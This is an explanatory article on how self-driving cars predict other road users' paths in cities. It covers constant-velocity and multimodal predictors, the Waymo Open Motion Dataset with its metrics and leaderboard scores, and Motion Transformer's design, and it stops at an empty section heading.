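# How self-driving cars predict other road users in cities, and where the predictions fail

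## What a self-driving car predicts, and how it uses the answer

Motion prediction is the part of a self-driving car's software that estimates where the people and vehicles around the car will go over the next few seconds. A road user (an "agent" in research papers) is anyone or anything moving in traffic other than the self-driving car itself. A model called the predictor uses the recent past of a scene to generate possible future paths for the road users in it. Another part of the system, the planner, uses these predictions to choose the car's own path.

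Cities make prediction hard. A driver on a motorway mostly stays in lane or changes lane, while a driver at a junction can go straight, turn, stop, or creep forward and then change their mind. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), also lists behaviours that a predictor has to allow for, including drivers running red lights or turning from the wrong lane and pedestrians stopping suddenly to check a phone.

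### One left turn, step by step

In its safety report, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, gives the example of a car waiting to turn left at a flashing yellow arrow in Mesa, Arizona (Waymo, 2020). The car has to move out into a five-lane intersection and find a gap in oncoming traffic. If it goes too early, it endangers the oncoming cars, and if it goes too late, it annoys the drivers behind it.

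Detection comes first. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses) scan the junction, and the software picks out objects and labels them, such as a car 60 metres away, a cyclist beside it and a pedestrian at the kerb. It then passes on a list of boxes with positions and labels, valid only for that instant.

Tracking links the boxes over time, so that a car in this scan is identified as the same car seen a tenth of a second ago. An object's linked past positions are its tracking history. In the Uber system described in *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018), the tracker passes on each object's box, position, velocity, acceleration, heading and how fast the heading is changing, ten times a second.

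The predictor combines those histories with a lane map, which the industry usually calls an HD map. It is made in advance, is accurate to centimetres, and shows lanes, their connections, crossings, signs and signals. Some newer systems instead use the car's own sensors to estimate the lane layout as it drives, producing an online map. For each road user, the predictor returns one or more predicted paths, which are sequences of future positions, usually with a probability attached to each path. In the Uber system, a path had 60 positions, one for every tenth of a second over six seconds.

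The planner then tests the car's options (go now, inch forward, wait) against the predicted paths, discards those that could end in a collision and picks a safe one from the rest. Outsiders can rarely tell which algorithms a company uses on the road, as Abdel Madjid and colleagues note, but a simple example shows the principle. Suppose waiting for the next gap carries a penalty of 1 and a collision carries a penalty of 1,000. If there is a 10% chance that the oncoming driver will continue straight into the car's path, going now has an expected penalty of 100, so the car waits until that chance falls below one in a thousand. The car can therefore wait indefinitely if the predictor never puts the chance that low, or pull out into traffic if the predictor does so too soon.

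Mistakes at one stage carry over to the next. *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Applications* (Mozaffari, Al-Jarrah and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a detector that uses the same label for ambulances and ordinary cars. Even an excellent predictor using that detector's output cannot anticipate that other drivers will pull over, because its input doesn't distinguish the ambulance from any other car.

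### Why a few seconds matter

A car that brakes at a steady rate needs a distance

d = v² / (2a)

to stop, where v is its speed when the brakes bite and a is the deceleration. Friction sets the limit on a: on a level road it is the friction coefficient times the acceleration due to gravity. Nave, in *Stopping Distance for Auto*, puts the coefficient at about 0.8 for good tyres on a good road, which allows nearly 8 m/s². A value of 7 m/s² is therefore hard braking with a little in reserve.

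At 25 mph, or 11.2 m/s, the braking distance d is 11.2² / 14, or about 9 metres, and the car takes 1.6 seconds to stop. At 40 mph, or 17.9 m/s, it needs about 23 metres and 2.6 seconds. The speed is 60% higher, but the braking distance is about 156% higher because it grows with the square of the speed. Each half second of delay before braking adds 5.6 metres at 25 mph and 8.9 metres at 40 mph.

If someone turns across the car's path 15 metres ahead and the car brakes at once, it stops with 6 metres to spare at 25 mph. At 40 mph, it is still doing about 23 mph when it reaches that point. If its planner had predicted the turn two seconds earlier, the car would have had another 36 metres in which to brake at that speed.

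For the left turn, the oncoming car's speed matters most. If the self-driving car needs four seconds to clear the far lanes, an oncoming car at 40 mph covers 72 metres in that time. The planner therefore needs to predict what a car most of a block away will do before the self-driving car starts to cross, since stopping halfway would leave it broadside to the traffic.

### Constant speed and heading

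The simplest predictor assumes that every road user keeps going exactly as it is going now. If a road user is at position x₀ with velocity v, its predicted position after t seconds is

x(t) = x₀ + v·t

and that is the whole model. It needs no training and no map. Versions differ only in how they measure v: Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, take the last two observed positions, while *Argoverse* (2019), a driving dataset, averages the velocity over the whole observed past.

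Suppose the oncoming car is 60 metres from the point where its path crosses the turn, travelling at a steady 15 m/s (34 mph). The model places it 45 metres away after one second, 30 after two, and at the crossing point after four. If the driver is instead braking gently, at 2 m/s², to turn off, the prediction is wrong by 1 metre after one second, which hardly matters, but by 16 metres after four, because the error grows with the square of the time (½at²). The error is dangerous when the car arrives sooner than predicted. A driver who accelerates at 2 m/s² to catch the light reaches the crossing point after 3.3 seconds, when the model still places the car 11 metres short of it.

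The error grows the same way in recorded traffic. When Cui and colleagues projected each tracked vehicle in Uber's recordings forward by physics alone, the average error was 0.54 metres after one second and 10.58 metres after six. On the *Argoverse 2* dataset (2023), predictions that assumed constant velocity were 17.44 metres off after six seconds, compared with 7.71 metres for a learned network that also made only one guess. *Argoverse 2* consists of scenes chosen for being hard to forecast, so the 17 metres overstates the error in everyday driving. The Uber recordings excluded only stationary vehicles, and their 10-metre error is still several lane widths.

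The model predicts pedestrians surprisingly well. Schöller and colleagues tested it on video of 1,950 pedestrians on university campuses and in walking zones. Its predictions of where people would be after 4.8 seconds were off by 0.83 metres on average, slightly better than two leading neural networks of the time, at 0.91 and 0.94. In the scene they illustrate, its largest error was for a pedestrian who suddenly turned sharply. This weakness matters for a car because the most important pedestrians to predict are those about to step off the kerb, and doing so often involves a similar change of direction. The walkways also had no traffic, so the test didn't include anyone waiting for a gap in it.

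Assuming that other road users will keep a constant velocity works for about a second in nearly any situation, and for longer on a straight road in steady traffic. It fails when people brake, turn or give way to each other, which they do most of the time at a city junction.

### Several paths, each with a probability

A better single guess does not solve this problem, because the same past movement can lead to different futures. Mozaffari and colleagues point out that a car slowing at a junction without changing its heading may be about to turn either way. A model forced to give one answer can predict a path that no driver would take.

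Suppose an oncoming car doing 10 m/s is equally likely to go straight on or to turn right into the side street. After four seconds, measured from where it is now:

| Path | Metres ahead | Metres to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 40 | 0 |
| Right turn | 15 | 12 |
| Average of the two | 27.5 | 6 |

If the kerb is 2 metres to the right of the car's line and the side street lies between 13 and 20 metres ahead, the averaged point is on the pavement past the far corner. Worse, a planner given only this path would treat the oncoming lane as clear, although a car is in it half the time.

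The model predicts the average because it is trained to minimise the squared distance between its prediction and what really happened. When the two outcomes are equally likely, the midpoint gives the lowest average error. It is 13.9 metres from either outcome, so its squared error is always 192. Predicting "straight" is right half the time and 27.7 metres off the other half, for an average squared error of 385, twice that of the midpoint. Training therefore favours the midpoint, even though it is a useless prediction.

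Cui and colleagues saw this in practice when their single-path network, shown a car at an intersection, predicted a path roughly between going straight and turning right. They changed the network to output several paths at once, with probabilities that sum to 1, and changed how it was trained. For each recorded example, training corrects the positions of only the path closest to the one the car actually took, and pushes that path's probability towards 1 and the others towards 0, so different outputs learn different manoeuvres. With two paths, the network separated going straight from turning right. With three, it added a left turn at lower probability, and with four, it split going straight into a fast and a slow version.

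After six seconds the single-path network was off by 4.14 metres on average, and the best of three paths by 2.31. Part of that gain is automatic, since the score uses only the closest path among those with a probability of at least 0.2. The average also mostly reflects vehicles going roughly straight, which made up about 95% of the test set. Their error was 2.18 metres, compared with 4.18 for left turns and 5.42 for right turns, the cases that matter at a junction. The probabilities were accurate, in that paths with a given probability turned out to be the best match about that often. They also change quickly. In one example the network gave a right turn a slightly higher probability than going straight, but the car kept straight on, and three time steps later the probability of the turn had dropped sharply. A planner that gets new predictions many times a second can wait for such a correction.

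Good predictions for each road user can still conflict. The oncoming car's most likely path may be the right turn, and a pedestrian's may be to cross that same side street, which would put them in the same spot at the same moment. Joint prediction means predicting the paths of several road users together, so that the paths are compatible. Mozaffari and colleagues found that many systems instead predicted each vehicle separately, because the number of combinations makes the full calculation require too much computation.

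### From written rules to learned models

Most self-driving systems on the road in 2018 still used hand-written prediction, according to Cui and colleagues. A Mercedes-Benz system matched each detected car to one or more lanes on the map and generated every path those lanes allowed. This works in common cases but fails when the match is wrong, as with a car that straddles two lanes. Each unusual situation also needs its own rule, and new situations come up in cities faster than engineers can write rules for them. A learned model instead finds patterns in recorded driving. Cui's team at Uber drove for 240 hours in Pittsburgh and Phoenix, which yielded 7.8 million examples, and trained a network on overhead pictures of each vehicle's surroundings. The network learned from this data that cars follow lanes, without a hand-written rule.

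*Why is Behavior Prediction Important for Autonomous Driving?* (Kapania, 2025), written for the self-driving company Motional, reports that larger learned models are more likely to make unrealistic predictions, such as that a car is about to parallel park when it is only slowing for a stop sign. A false prediction that a neighbouring car will cut in can make the self-driving car tap its brakes unnecessarily.

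These steps have since become less separate. Kapania writes that prediction models at first fed a separate, rule-based planner, but now increasingly generate the car's own path too. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single large model that predicts what other road users will do, produces maps and proposes the car's path. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. The model still outputs explicit objects and lanes, partly so that this layer can use them in its checks.

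### Tests, driverless service and recalls

Engineers test this in two ways. An open-loop test compares predicted paths with recorded ones, and nothing in the recording reacts to the car. In a closed-loop test, the car drives in a simulation, where its actions change what happens next. For the Mesa left turn, Waymo rebuilt the junction in simulation and varied the speed of oncoming cars and the timing of the lights to see whether the car still found a safe gap.

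Driverless taxis run at Level 4, "High Driving Automation", on the 0-to-5 scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A Level 4 car does all the driving within a set area and under set conditions, and if something fails, it brings itself to a safe stop without needing a human to take over.

Remote assistance is advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless car when the car requests it. The car still does the steering and braking. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 such staff are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, and that the software may reject their suggestions. How much the cars depend on these staff is unknown, because all seven companies asked for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, declined to say how often their staff step in.

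A recall report, or Part 573 report, is the filing in which a US manufacturer describes a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. For driverless fleets the remedy is usually a software update, so a recalled car may never go to a workshop.

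## The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, its recordings and its scores

Learned predictors need a great deal of recorded traffic, and most researchers have no fleet of cars to record it with. In March 2021 Waymo released some of its recordings for non-commercial use as the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Researchers train predictors on the dataset and rank them on a part that Waymo holds back as a test. According to Waymo's *About* page, the dataset contains 103,354 clips of 20 seconds each, or 574 hours, from San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Detroit and Seattle. The clips give the position of every tracked road user ten times a second, and the usual task is to predict positions over the next eight seconds. Waymo trains its own cars on far more data.

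### From a drive to a training example

The raw sensor data in a recording doesn't identify which lidar points belong to a car and which to a pedestrian. Labelling it all by hand would have cost too much, so Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues used an automatic system, described in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset. The system first detects and tracks objects much as a car's own software does. A separate network then uses each object's whole track, with all the lidar points that fell on the object, to correct the boxes around it so that they are consistent over time.

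This system runs after the drive, with far more computing power than a car carries, and it can use scans from both before and after a given instant. If a van half hides a car at one moment and the car comes into full view two seconds later, the later scans help the system work out the car's size and position at the earlier moment. Ettinger and colleagues compared the system's boxes with hand-made labels on five recordings and found them about as accurate as human labellers' boxes and much better than those of an ordinary onboard detector. On the road, a predictor relies on tracking histories from the car's own detector, which can't use later scans. Those histories have more jumps and gaps, so scores on the dataset probably overstate how accurate the predictor would be in traffic.

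Most driving is uneventful, as Waymo (2021) pointed out, and a network trained mainly on cars going straight learns little about junctions. Ettinger and colleagues therefore searched a far larger store of recordings for moments when road users affected each other. They combined simple conditions, such as one car changing lanes or two road users crossing the same spot within a certain time, into database queries. They used these to find merges, lane changes and turns, vehicles meeting pedestrians or cyclists, and road users who came close together or accelerated hard. They then cut each clip so that the interaction fell near the middle, and marked the pair involved.

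They also checked that the marked pairs influence each other, using a model that can forecast one road user's path with or without knowing what the other will do. If the two don't influence each other, that knowledge should not change the forecast. They measured the change by the KL divergence, a number that grows as two probability distributions differ more. It was above 10 for 73% of pairs in the interactive part of the data, compared with 48% in the ordinary part.

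Each training example is a 9.1-second window from one clip, with ten samples of the past, one of the present and 80 of the future. The predictor receives the first 11 samples and must predict the rest. A training clip yields seven overlapping windows, so the 70% of clips that Waymo assigns to training become about half a million examples. Another 15% are for checking models during development, and the last 15% are the test set, whose futures Waymo keeps secret. Waymo divides the clips by date and recording car, so all of a car's recordings from one day are in the same set. It does not divide them by place, so junctions in the test set may also appear in the training set.

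In the standard test, a model predicts the paths of up to eight road users per window, selected with a preference for those that do not go straight. In the interactive test, it predicts only the paths of the marked pair. That pair is two vehicles in 77.5% of the interactive test's development scenes, a vehicle and a pedestrian in 14.9%, and a vehicle and a cyclist in 7.6%.

Every clip comes with a map of its surroundings, including lane centres and boundaries, road edges, crossings, stop signs and speed bumps. The data also include the state of the traffic lights and the lanes each light controls. Waymo has since added lane connections (August 2021), driveway entrances and lidar points (March 2023), and camera data as numerical summaries instead of pictures (March 2024), but it has not added recordings of any new driving.

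Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, cite a finding that 71.7% of the dataset's traffic light states are unknown or missing. This may be why the lights helped so little in tests by Ettinger and colleagues. Adding them to the map reduced the network's average error for vehicles over eight seconds from 1.54 to 1.52 metres.

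### Two other datasets

*Argoverse 2* resembles Waymo's dataset in size and purpose. nuScenes is much smaller, and its makers designed it mainly for detecting objects.

| | Waymo Open Motion Dataset | Argoverse 2 | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 103,354 of 20 s | 250,000 of 11 s | 1,000 of 20 s |
| Total time | 574 hours | 763 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Cities | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Samples per second | 10 | 10 | 2 |
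| Past given | 1 s | 5 s | 2 s |
| Future to predict | 8 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Kinds of road user scored | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Scenes picked for interest | Yes | Yes | No |

*Argoverse 2* gives a predictor five seconds of history, enough to show that a driver has been slowing and speeding up while looking for an address. Waymo gives only one second, which shows little more than current speed, heading and acceleration, and requires predictions further ahead. *Argoverse 2* also scores buses and motorcyclists separately, while Waymo's only categories are vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

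### Measuring the distance from the truth

On Waymo's test, a predictor may submit up to six paths for each road user, each with a confidence. Write sₖ(t) for the position in path k at time step t, ŝ(t) for the recorded position, T for the last step, and ‖ ‖ for the straight-line distance between two points. The minimum average displacement error (minADE) is then

minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖sₖ(t) − ŝ(t)‖

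which is the average distance from the truth along the best of the six paths. The minimum final displacement error (minFDE) looks only at the end point:

minFDE = minₖ ‖sₖ(T) − ŝ(T)‖

The miss rate counts outright failures:

miss rate = road users whom all the paths miss / all road users predicted

A predicted path counts as a hit at eight seconds if it is within 3 metres sideways and 6 metres lengthwise of the road user's actual position. The limits are tighter at five seconds (1.8 and 3.6 metres) and at three seconds (1 and 2 metres). For slower road users, the limits are multiplied by a factor that falls from 1 at 11 m/s to 0.5 at 1.4 m/s. A cyclist at 6.2 m/s is halfway between those speeds, so the factor is 0.75 and the limits at eight seconds are 2.25 and 4.5 metres. For a fast car, 3 metres sideways is most of a lane's width, so a predicted path can count as a hit even if it puts the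 car largely in the wrong lane.

None of these scores depends on the confidences. Suppose a predictor gives 90% to a path that ends 20 metres from where an oncoming car really goes, and 10% to a path that ends 1 metre from it. The two ways of scoring it are:

minFDE = min(20, 1) = 1 metre

probability-weighted error = 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1 = 18.1 metres

If the predictor swapped the two probabilities, the weighted error would drop to 2.9 metres and the minFDE would still be 1 metre. Either way, the prediction would count as a hit in the miss rate at eight seconds.

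A best-of-six score counts only the most accurate of six predicted paths. But the planner has to act before anyone knows which path that is, and each of the other five can make the car brake for no reason or wait when it could go.

BANet, which won the 2022 *Argoverse 2* challenge, had a final error of 1.36 metres for the best of its six paths and 4.61 metres for its most confident one. Ettinger and colleagues also found that minADE keeps falling as a model submits more paths, even when its confidences are poor.

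### Scoring the confidences

Mean average precision (mAP), which Ettinger and colleagues adapted from object detection, does take account of confidence. Waymo first sorts road users by the shape of the path they really took: straight, straight but drifting left or right, left turn, right turn, U-turn to either side, or stationary. For each of these eight shapes, it puts the predicted paths from all scenes into one list, the most confident first, and marks each path as a hit or a miss. Only one path per road user can count as a hit. At each point in the list,

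precision = hits so far / paths so far

recall = hits so far / all road users of that shape

The average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall,

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

where p(r) is the best precision at any recall of r or more. The mAP is the mean of the eight AP values, so a rare shape such as a U-turn counts as much as driving straight.

Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* page gives an example of four predictions with confidences of 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, in which only the 0.5 prediction is right. Precision and recall are both zero when only the most confident prediction is counted. When the top two are counted, precision is 50% and recall is 100%. The AP is therefore 0.5, and it would have been 1 if the right prediction had ranked first.

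The predictor that put 90% on the wrong path would also score 0.5 on that one car, as would one that put 51% on the wrong path and 49% on the right one, because only the order matters. The 90% lowers the score in the full list, where a confident miss ranks above every less confident hit and reduces the precision at each of them. A good mAP still does not show that events predicted at 90% happen 90% of the time, which Cui and colleagues checked separately for their network.

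Waymo now ranks entries by soft mAP, which ignores extra matching paths for the same road user instead of counting them as errors. *Argoverse 2* uses a simpler score, the Brier-minFDE, which adds (1 − p)² to the minFDE, where p is the probability given to the best path. With a minFDE of 1, the predictor that gave the best path 10% would score 1 + 0.9² = 1.81, compared with 1.01 if it had given that path 90%. The penalty can't exceed 1, so a model can still make up for bad probabilities with a slightly closer path.

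For a pair of road users, the predictor submits up to six joint predictions, each with a path for both. To score a hit, at least one prediction must have both paths right. If one prediction is right only about the car and another only about the pedestrian, the model scores a miss, because neither prediction describes what happened.

### Leading scores, 2021 to 2026

Ettinger and colleagues published the first baseline scores. A model that assumed constant velocity had an average error of 11.0 metres for vehicles over eight seconds, and 95% of its predictions missed. Their best network, an LSTM (which reads a sequence one step at a time), cut the error to 1.34 metres and the miss rate to 24% on the test set, though it predicted six paths and the simple model only one. Its mAP for vehicles was 0.24. On interacting pairs, where both paths had to be right together, its average error rose to 2.46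 metres and its mAP fell to 0.08.

Shi, Jiang and colleagues won the 2022 challenge with MTR-A, which was built on their Motion Transformer. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives later scores on the test for single road users. In 2024 MTR v3, which used lidar data and combined several models, reached a soft mAP of 0.497. The team's own entry, ModeSeq, won the track without lidar at 0.474, just ahead of RMP Ensemble at 0.473. These scores are averages over three, five and eight seconds and all kinds of road user, so they can't be compared directly with the 2021 figure for vehicles at eight seconds. In March 2024 Waymo also changed how it sorts paths by shape, which shifted the scores slightly.

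The ranking of the entries depends on which score is used. RMP Ensemble had a lower miss rate than ModeSeq (11.1% against 12.0%). When Zhou and colleagues combined several versions of ModeSeq, the soft mAP rose from 0.449 to 0.474, but the minADE got worse, from 0.53 to 0.57 metres. That is worthwhile for winning the challenge but might not be for building a planner.

The 2025 challenge for interacting pairs was harder. The leading entries and Waymo's LSTM baseline scored as follows, according to Zhou and colleagues:

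| Entry | Soft mAP | Miss rate | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's LSTM baseline | 0.069 | 78% | 5.03 m |
| RetroMotion | 0.256 | 43% | 2.09 m |
| BeTop-ens | 0.257 | 44% | 2.28 m |
| TrajFlow | 0.259 | 42% | 2.15 m |
| IMPACT | 0.272 | 43% | 2.27 m |
| Parallel ModeSeq | 0.298 | 38% | 1.69 m |

Parallel ModeSeq had the best result on all three scores. It makes each new path depend on the earlier ones so that its six predictions are not near copies of each other. It still missed more than a third of the pairs, and 49% of those that included a cyclist. In 19% of cases, its most confident prediction had a road user overlapping something else in the scene.

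Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal contest for 2026, although the leaderboards still accept entries. Progress on *Argoverse 2* has been slow. BANet had the best Brier-minFDE, 1.92, in December 2022, and Zhou and colleagues report 1.87 for ModeSeq in 2026. The minFDE improved from 1.36 to 1.26 metres over the same period.

### What the recordings leave out

Crashes are almost certainly rare in the data. At an average of 20 mph, 574 hours of driving covers about 11,500 miles, roughly what an American motorist drives in a year, and most motorists go many years between crashes. Waymo's queries favoured close encounters and hard acceleration, but none targeted collisions. A predictor trained on these clips therefore learns from many close encounters in which someone gave way, and from few or no collisions.

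The labels put ambulances, school buses and family cars in a single vehicle class, so rare vehicles are hard to find. The only clue to the type is the size of the bounding box.

Waymo's dataset also leaves out a lot because it covers only six cities, all of them American. *Argoverse 2* reports 15 times as many motorcycles and mopeds in Miami as in Detroit, and warns that pedestrians' habits may also differ between cities. Waymo's dataset includes Detroit but not Miami.

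The recordings are also of little use for studying how people react to driverless cars, because they mix clips in which a person drove Waymo's car with clips in which the software did, and no label shows which is which. If drivers more readily cut in front of a car that they expect to yield, a predictor cannot learn this from the data. Zhang and colleagues add that all the driving was recorded before the 2021 release, and Waymo's software has changed a great deal since.

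Zhang and colleagues filmed driverless taxis from a helicopter over Phoenix and Chandler, Arizona, in January 2023. They compared 38 episodes of slowing to a stop behind another vehicle with 775 from Waymo's dataset. Their measure lines up two episodes in time and adds up the differences in gap and speed. The Phoenix episodes differed from Waymo's by more than Waymo's differed from each other, and none of 5,000 random reshufflings of the two groups produced so large a difference. Lane changes gave a similar result, though from only 13 Phoenix cases. Waymo's dataset had too few short gaps between vehicles and too little sharp braking.

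The study cannot identify the cause, because the years, streets, sensors and driving software all differed. The automatic labelling is one possible cause, since a system that smooths each track may also smooth away sudden braking. Either way, a predictor trained on these clips is likely to predict gentler driving than occurs on the road, and sharp braking is what a following car most needs to predict.

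Newer datasets concentrate on rare events. *WOD-E2E*, which Xu, Lin and colleagues built at Waymo (2025), has 4,021 clips of situations such as construction zones, cut-ins, animals or furniture in the road, and special vehicles. In one set of 6.4 million recorded miles, automatic searches flagged 6,888 miles (0.1%) as unusual, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or about 0.03% of the driving. *nuReasoning* (2026) also covers rare driving situations, with an emphasis on reasoning.

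*WOD-E2E* scores the self-driving car's own path, though, so it does not fill the gap for predictors. A system can do well on it without predicting anyone else's path. Xu and colleagues had experts rate three possible paths for the car in each situation from 0 to 10, and a system's score depends on how closely its path matches the highly rated ones. The team chose this method partly because scores based on collisions need the future positions of everything nearby, which are hard to label for something like a flock of birds.

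## Motion Transformer, predicting one road user at a time

Motion Transformer is a neural network that takes one road user, its surroundings and the lane map, and predicts several possible paths for that road user, each with a probability. Shi, Jiang and colleagues introduced it in *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement* (2022), and the challenge winners MTR-A and MTR v3 are based on it. *Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions* (2024) calls it a foundation of current research on vehicle prediction. Many later predictors keep most of its parts and change one or two.

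### The scene as rows of numbers

Cui's network at Uber received each vehicle's surroundings as an overhead picture. Most of the picture is empty, and a network that processes it in small patches has trouble connecting a lane with the place it leads to 60 metres away. *VectorNet* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) replaced the picture with polylines, which are chains of short straight segments. The segments join evenly spaced points along a lane's centre, or a car's tracked positions at intervals of a tenth of a second. Each segment is one row of numbers containing its start, end, attributes and the number of the polyline it belongs to.

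Suppose a car is approaching a junction at 10 m/s while braking gently, at 2 m/s², and a right-turn lane begins 12 metres ahead. With positions in metres ahead of the car and metres to its right, some of the rows are:

| Segment | Start | End | Attributes | Polyline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 1.0 to 0.9 s ago | (−11.00, 0) | (−9.81, 0) | vehicle, −1.0 s | 1 |
| Car, 0.1 s ago to now | (−1.01, 0) | (0, 0) | vehicle, −0.1 s | 1 |
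| Right-turn lane, first piece | (12.0, 0) | (16.0, 1.1) | lane centre, 15 mph | 7 |
| Right-turn lane, second piece | (16.0, 1.1) | (18.9, 4.0) | lane centre, 15 mph | 7 |
| Right-turn lane, third piece | (18.9, 4.0) | (20.0, 8.0) | lane centre, 15 mph | 7 |

The car's steps shrink from 1.19 to 1.01 metres, so it is braking. Motion Transformer uses nearly the same format, with extra columns for the car's size, heading and velocity. It cuts lanes into pieces roughly 10 metres long, with points only about half a metre apart.

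The format needs much less computation than pictures do. Gao and colleagues compared VectorNet with a picture-based network that took ten frames of 400 by 400 pixels with three colour values each, or 4.8 million numbers per prediction. VectorNet was at least as accurate, with 70% fewer parameters and about a tenth of the arithmetic. Motion Transformer's map input is 768 polylines of up to 20 points each, or at most 15,360 points.

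These rows do not record which lane leads into which. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lane Graph Representations for Motion Forecasting*, added that information in a network called LaneGCN. Each lane segment has links to the segment before it, the segment after it, and the nearest segments of the lanes to its left and right that a driver may legally enter. The network repeatedly updates each segment's numbers from those of its linked segments:

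new x = x·W₀ + Σₖ (sum of the x of all segments linked by type k)·Wₖ

Here x is the list of numbers that describes a segment, k is one of the four types of link, and each W is a table of weights learned in training. In the example, the last segment before the junction has links to the first segments of the right turn, the left turn and the lane straight on. It has no link to the oncoming lane, although that lane is only a few metres away. Some updates skip up to 32 segments along the lane, so information from far ahead reaches a fast car's position in a few steps.

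Motion Transformer represents the map as polylines, as VectorNet does, but omits LaneGCN's links between lanes. Each map point has a position, a direction and a line type, and the network has to infer from these which lanes join. Several later designs include the links again.

### Attention

A small network first condenses each polyline into a list of 256 numbers, called a token, with one token for each nearby road user and one for each piece of the map. The model then combines the tokens, since the right-turn lane matters to the car in the example and a parked van behind it probably does not.

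Attention is the operation that does this, and a transformer is a network made mostly of attention layers. From each token, the network calculates three new lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update the car's token, it multiplies the car's query by the key of every other token, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives one score s for each token. It turns the scores into weights that sum to 1,

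wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

and the result is the average of all the values with these weights. Suppose the car's query scores 2 with the right-turn lane, 1 with the lane straight on and 0 with the parked van. The exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the car's new token takes most of its information from the right-turn lane. Nobody writes a rule that braking cars should be matched with turning lanes. Training adjusts the weights that produce the queries and keys until the matches improve the predictions.

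The encoder, the first half of Motion Transformer, has six such layers. Full attention among 768 map polylines would need about 590,000 scores per layer, and the computer ran out of memory when Shi and colleagues tried it. They therefore used local attention, which limits each token to its 16 nearest neighbours and needs only about 12,000 scores. This also improved the predictions. With 512 polylines, which fitted into memory either way, the mAP was 0.339 with local attention and 0.328 with full attention. Increasing the number of neighbours from 16 to 64 lowered the mAP.

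The encoder also makes one rough forecast for every road user in the scene and adds these forecasts to the tokens. A prediction for a car waiting to turn left can then take account of where the oncoming car will probably be in three seconds, as well as where it has been. After eight seconds, the rough forecasts were off by an average of 3.5 metres for vehicles and 6.4 metres for cyclists.

### Intention points

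Some earlier predictors found different possible futures by scoring a dense set of possible destinations, which takes a lot of computation. Others produced all their paths from the same token, but they trained slowly and tended to predict only the most common manoeuvres. Shi and colleagues instead gave the network 64 fixed destinations, called intention points, for each kind of road user.

Shi and colleagues found the points by k-means clustering of the places where road users in the training data ended up after eight seconds, relative to where they started. K-means begins with 64 points and assigns every endpoint to the nearest one. It then moves each point to the average of the endpoints assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the points stop moving. For vehicles, this gives a row of points straight ahead, for different speeds, and others to the sides, for turns. Clustering puts more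 points where more road users ended up. When they replaced the clustered points with an even 8-by-8 grid, the miss rate rose from 16.7% to 19.7%.

The network turns each point's coordinates into a list of numbers that serves as an attention query. Each of the 64 queries produces one path, and the decoder, the second half of the network, improves the paths over six layers.

In each layer, the 64 queries first exchange information through attention. Each query then collects information from the road users' tokens and from the 128 map polylines closest to its current path. The network uses this information to calculate a new path for each query, and the end of that path determines where the next layer searches the map. The first layer has no path yet, so it searches around each query's intention point. A right-turn query might start with a path that cuts the corner. The next layer would then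 collect the polylines along that path, including the kerb and the lane centre, and could produce a path that follows the lane.

### The output and the loss

For each of its 64 paths and each future time step, the network gives the centre of a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution over positions, along with its width in each direction and its tilt. It also gives each path a probability p. The probability density of finding the road user at position o at a given time is the sum over all the paths:

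P(o) = Σₖ pₖ · Nₖ(o)

Nₖ(o) = exp(−z/2) / (2π·σₐ·σᵣ·√(1 − ρ²))

z = [(dₐ/σₐ)² + (dᵣ/σᵣ)² − 2ρ·dₐ·dᵣ/(σₐ·σᵣ)] / (1 − ρ²)

Here dₐ and dᵣ are the distances from o to the centre of path k, ahead and to the right. σₐ and σᵣ are the widths in those two directions, and ρ is the tilt, which is zero if errors in the two directions are unrelated. This sum, called a Gaussian mixture, can put 60% of the probability around one exit of a junction, 30% around another and almost none in between.

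Training needs a number that is low when the recorded position was likely according to the prediction. This number, the loss, is the negative logarithm of one path's share of the density, leaving out a constant:

L = log σₐ + log σᵣ + ½·log(1 − ρ²) + z/2 − log p

The loss is lowest when the widths match the size of the errors. For an error of 2 metres in one direction, a width of 1 metre gives log 1 + 2²/2 = 2.0, a width of 4 metres gives log 4 + 0.5²/2 = 1.5, and a width of 2 metres gives the lowest value, 1.2.

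For each training example, this loss applies only to the path, out of 64, whose intention point is closest to where the road user ended up. A recording contains only one future, so if training moved all 64 paths towards it, they would end up in much the same place. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* that training on the full mixture, where all the paths share each example, often has the same result.

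Cui's network instead trained whichever predicted path was closest to the recorded one. Early in training all the paths are poor, so a different output may be closest each time, and this gets worse as the number of paths grows. Motion Transformer's intention points never move, so the same query is trained on all the right turns of a certain length from the beginning.

Shi and colleagues tested both rules. With many queries, choosing by the fixed points gave much better mAP and miss rates. With only six, the fixed points left too many destinations uncovered, so choosing by the predicted path worked better. The six-query version, MTR-e2e, had a lower average error than the standard model (0.52 metres against 0.60) but a worse mAP (0.32 against 0.42).

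### A junction with three intention points

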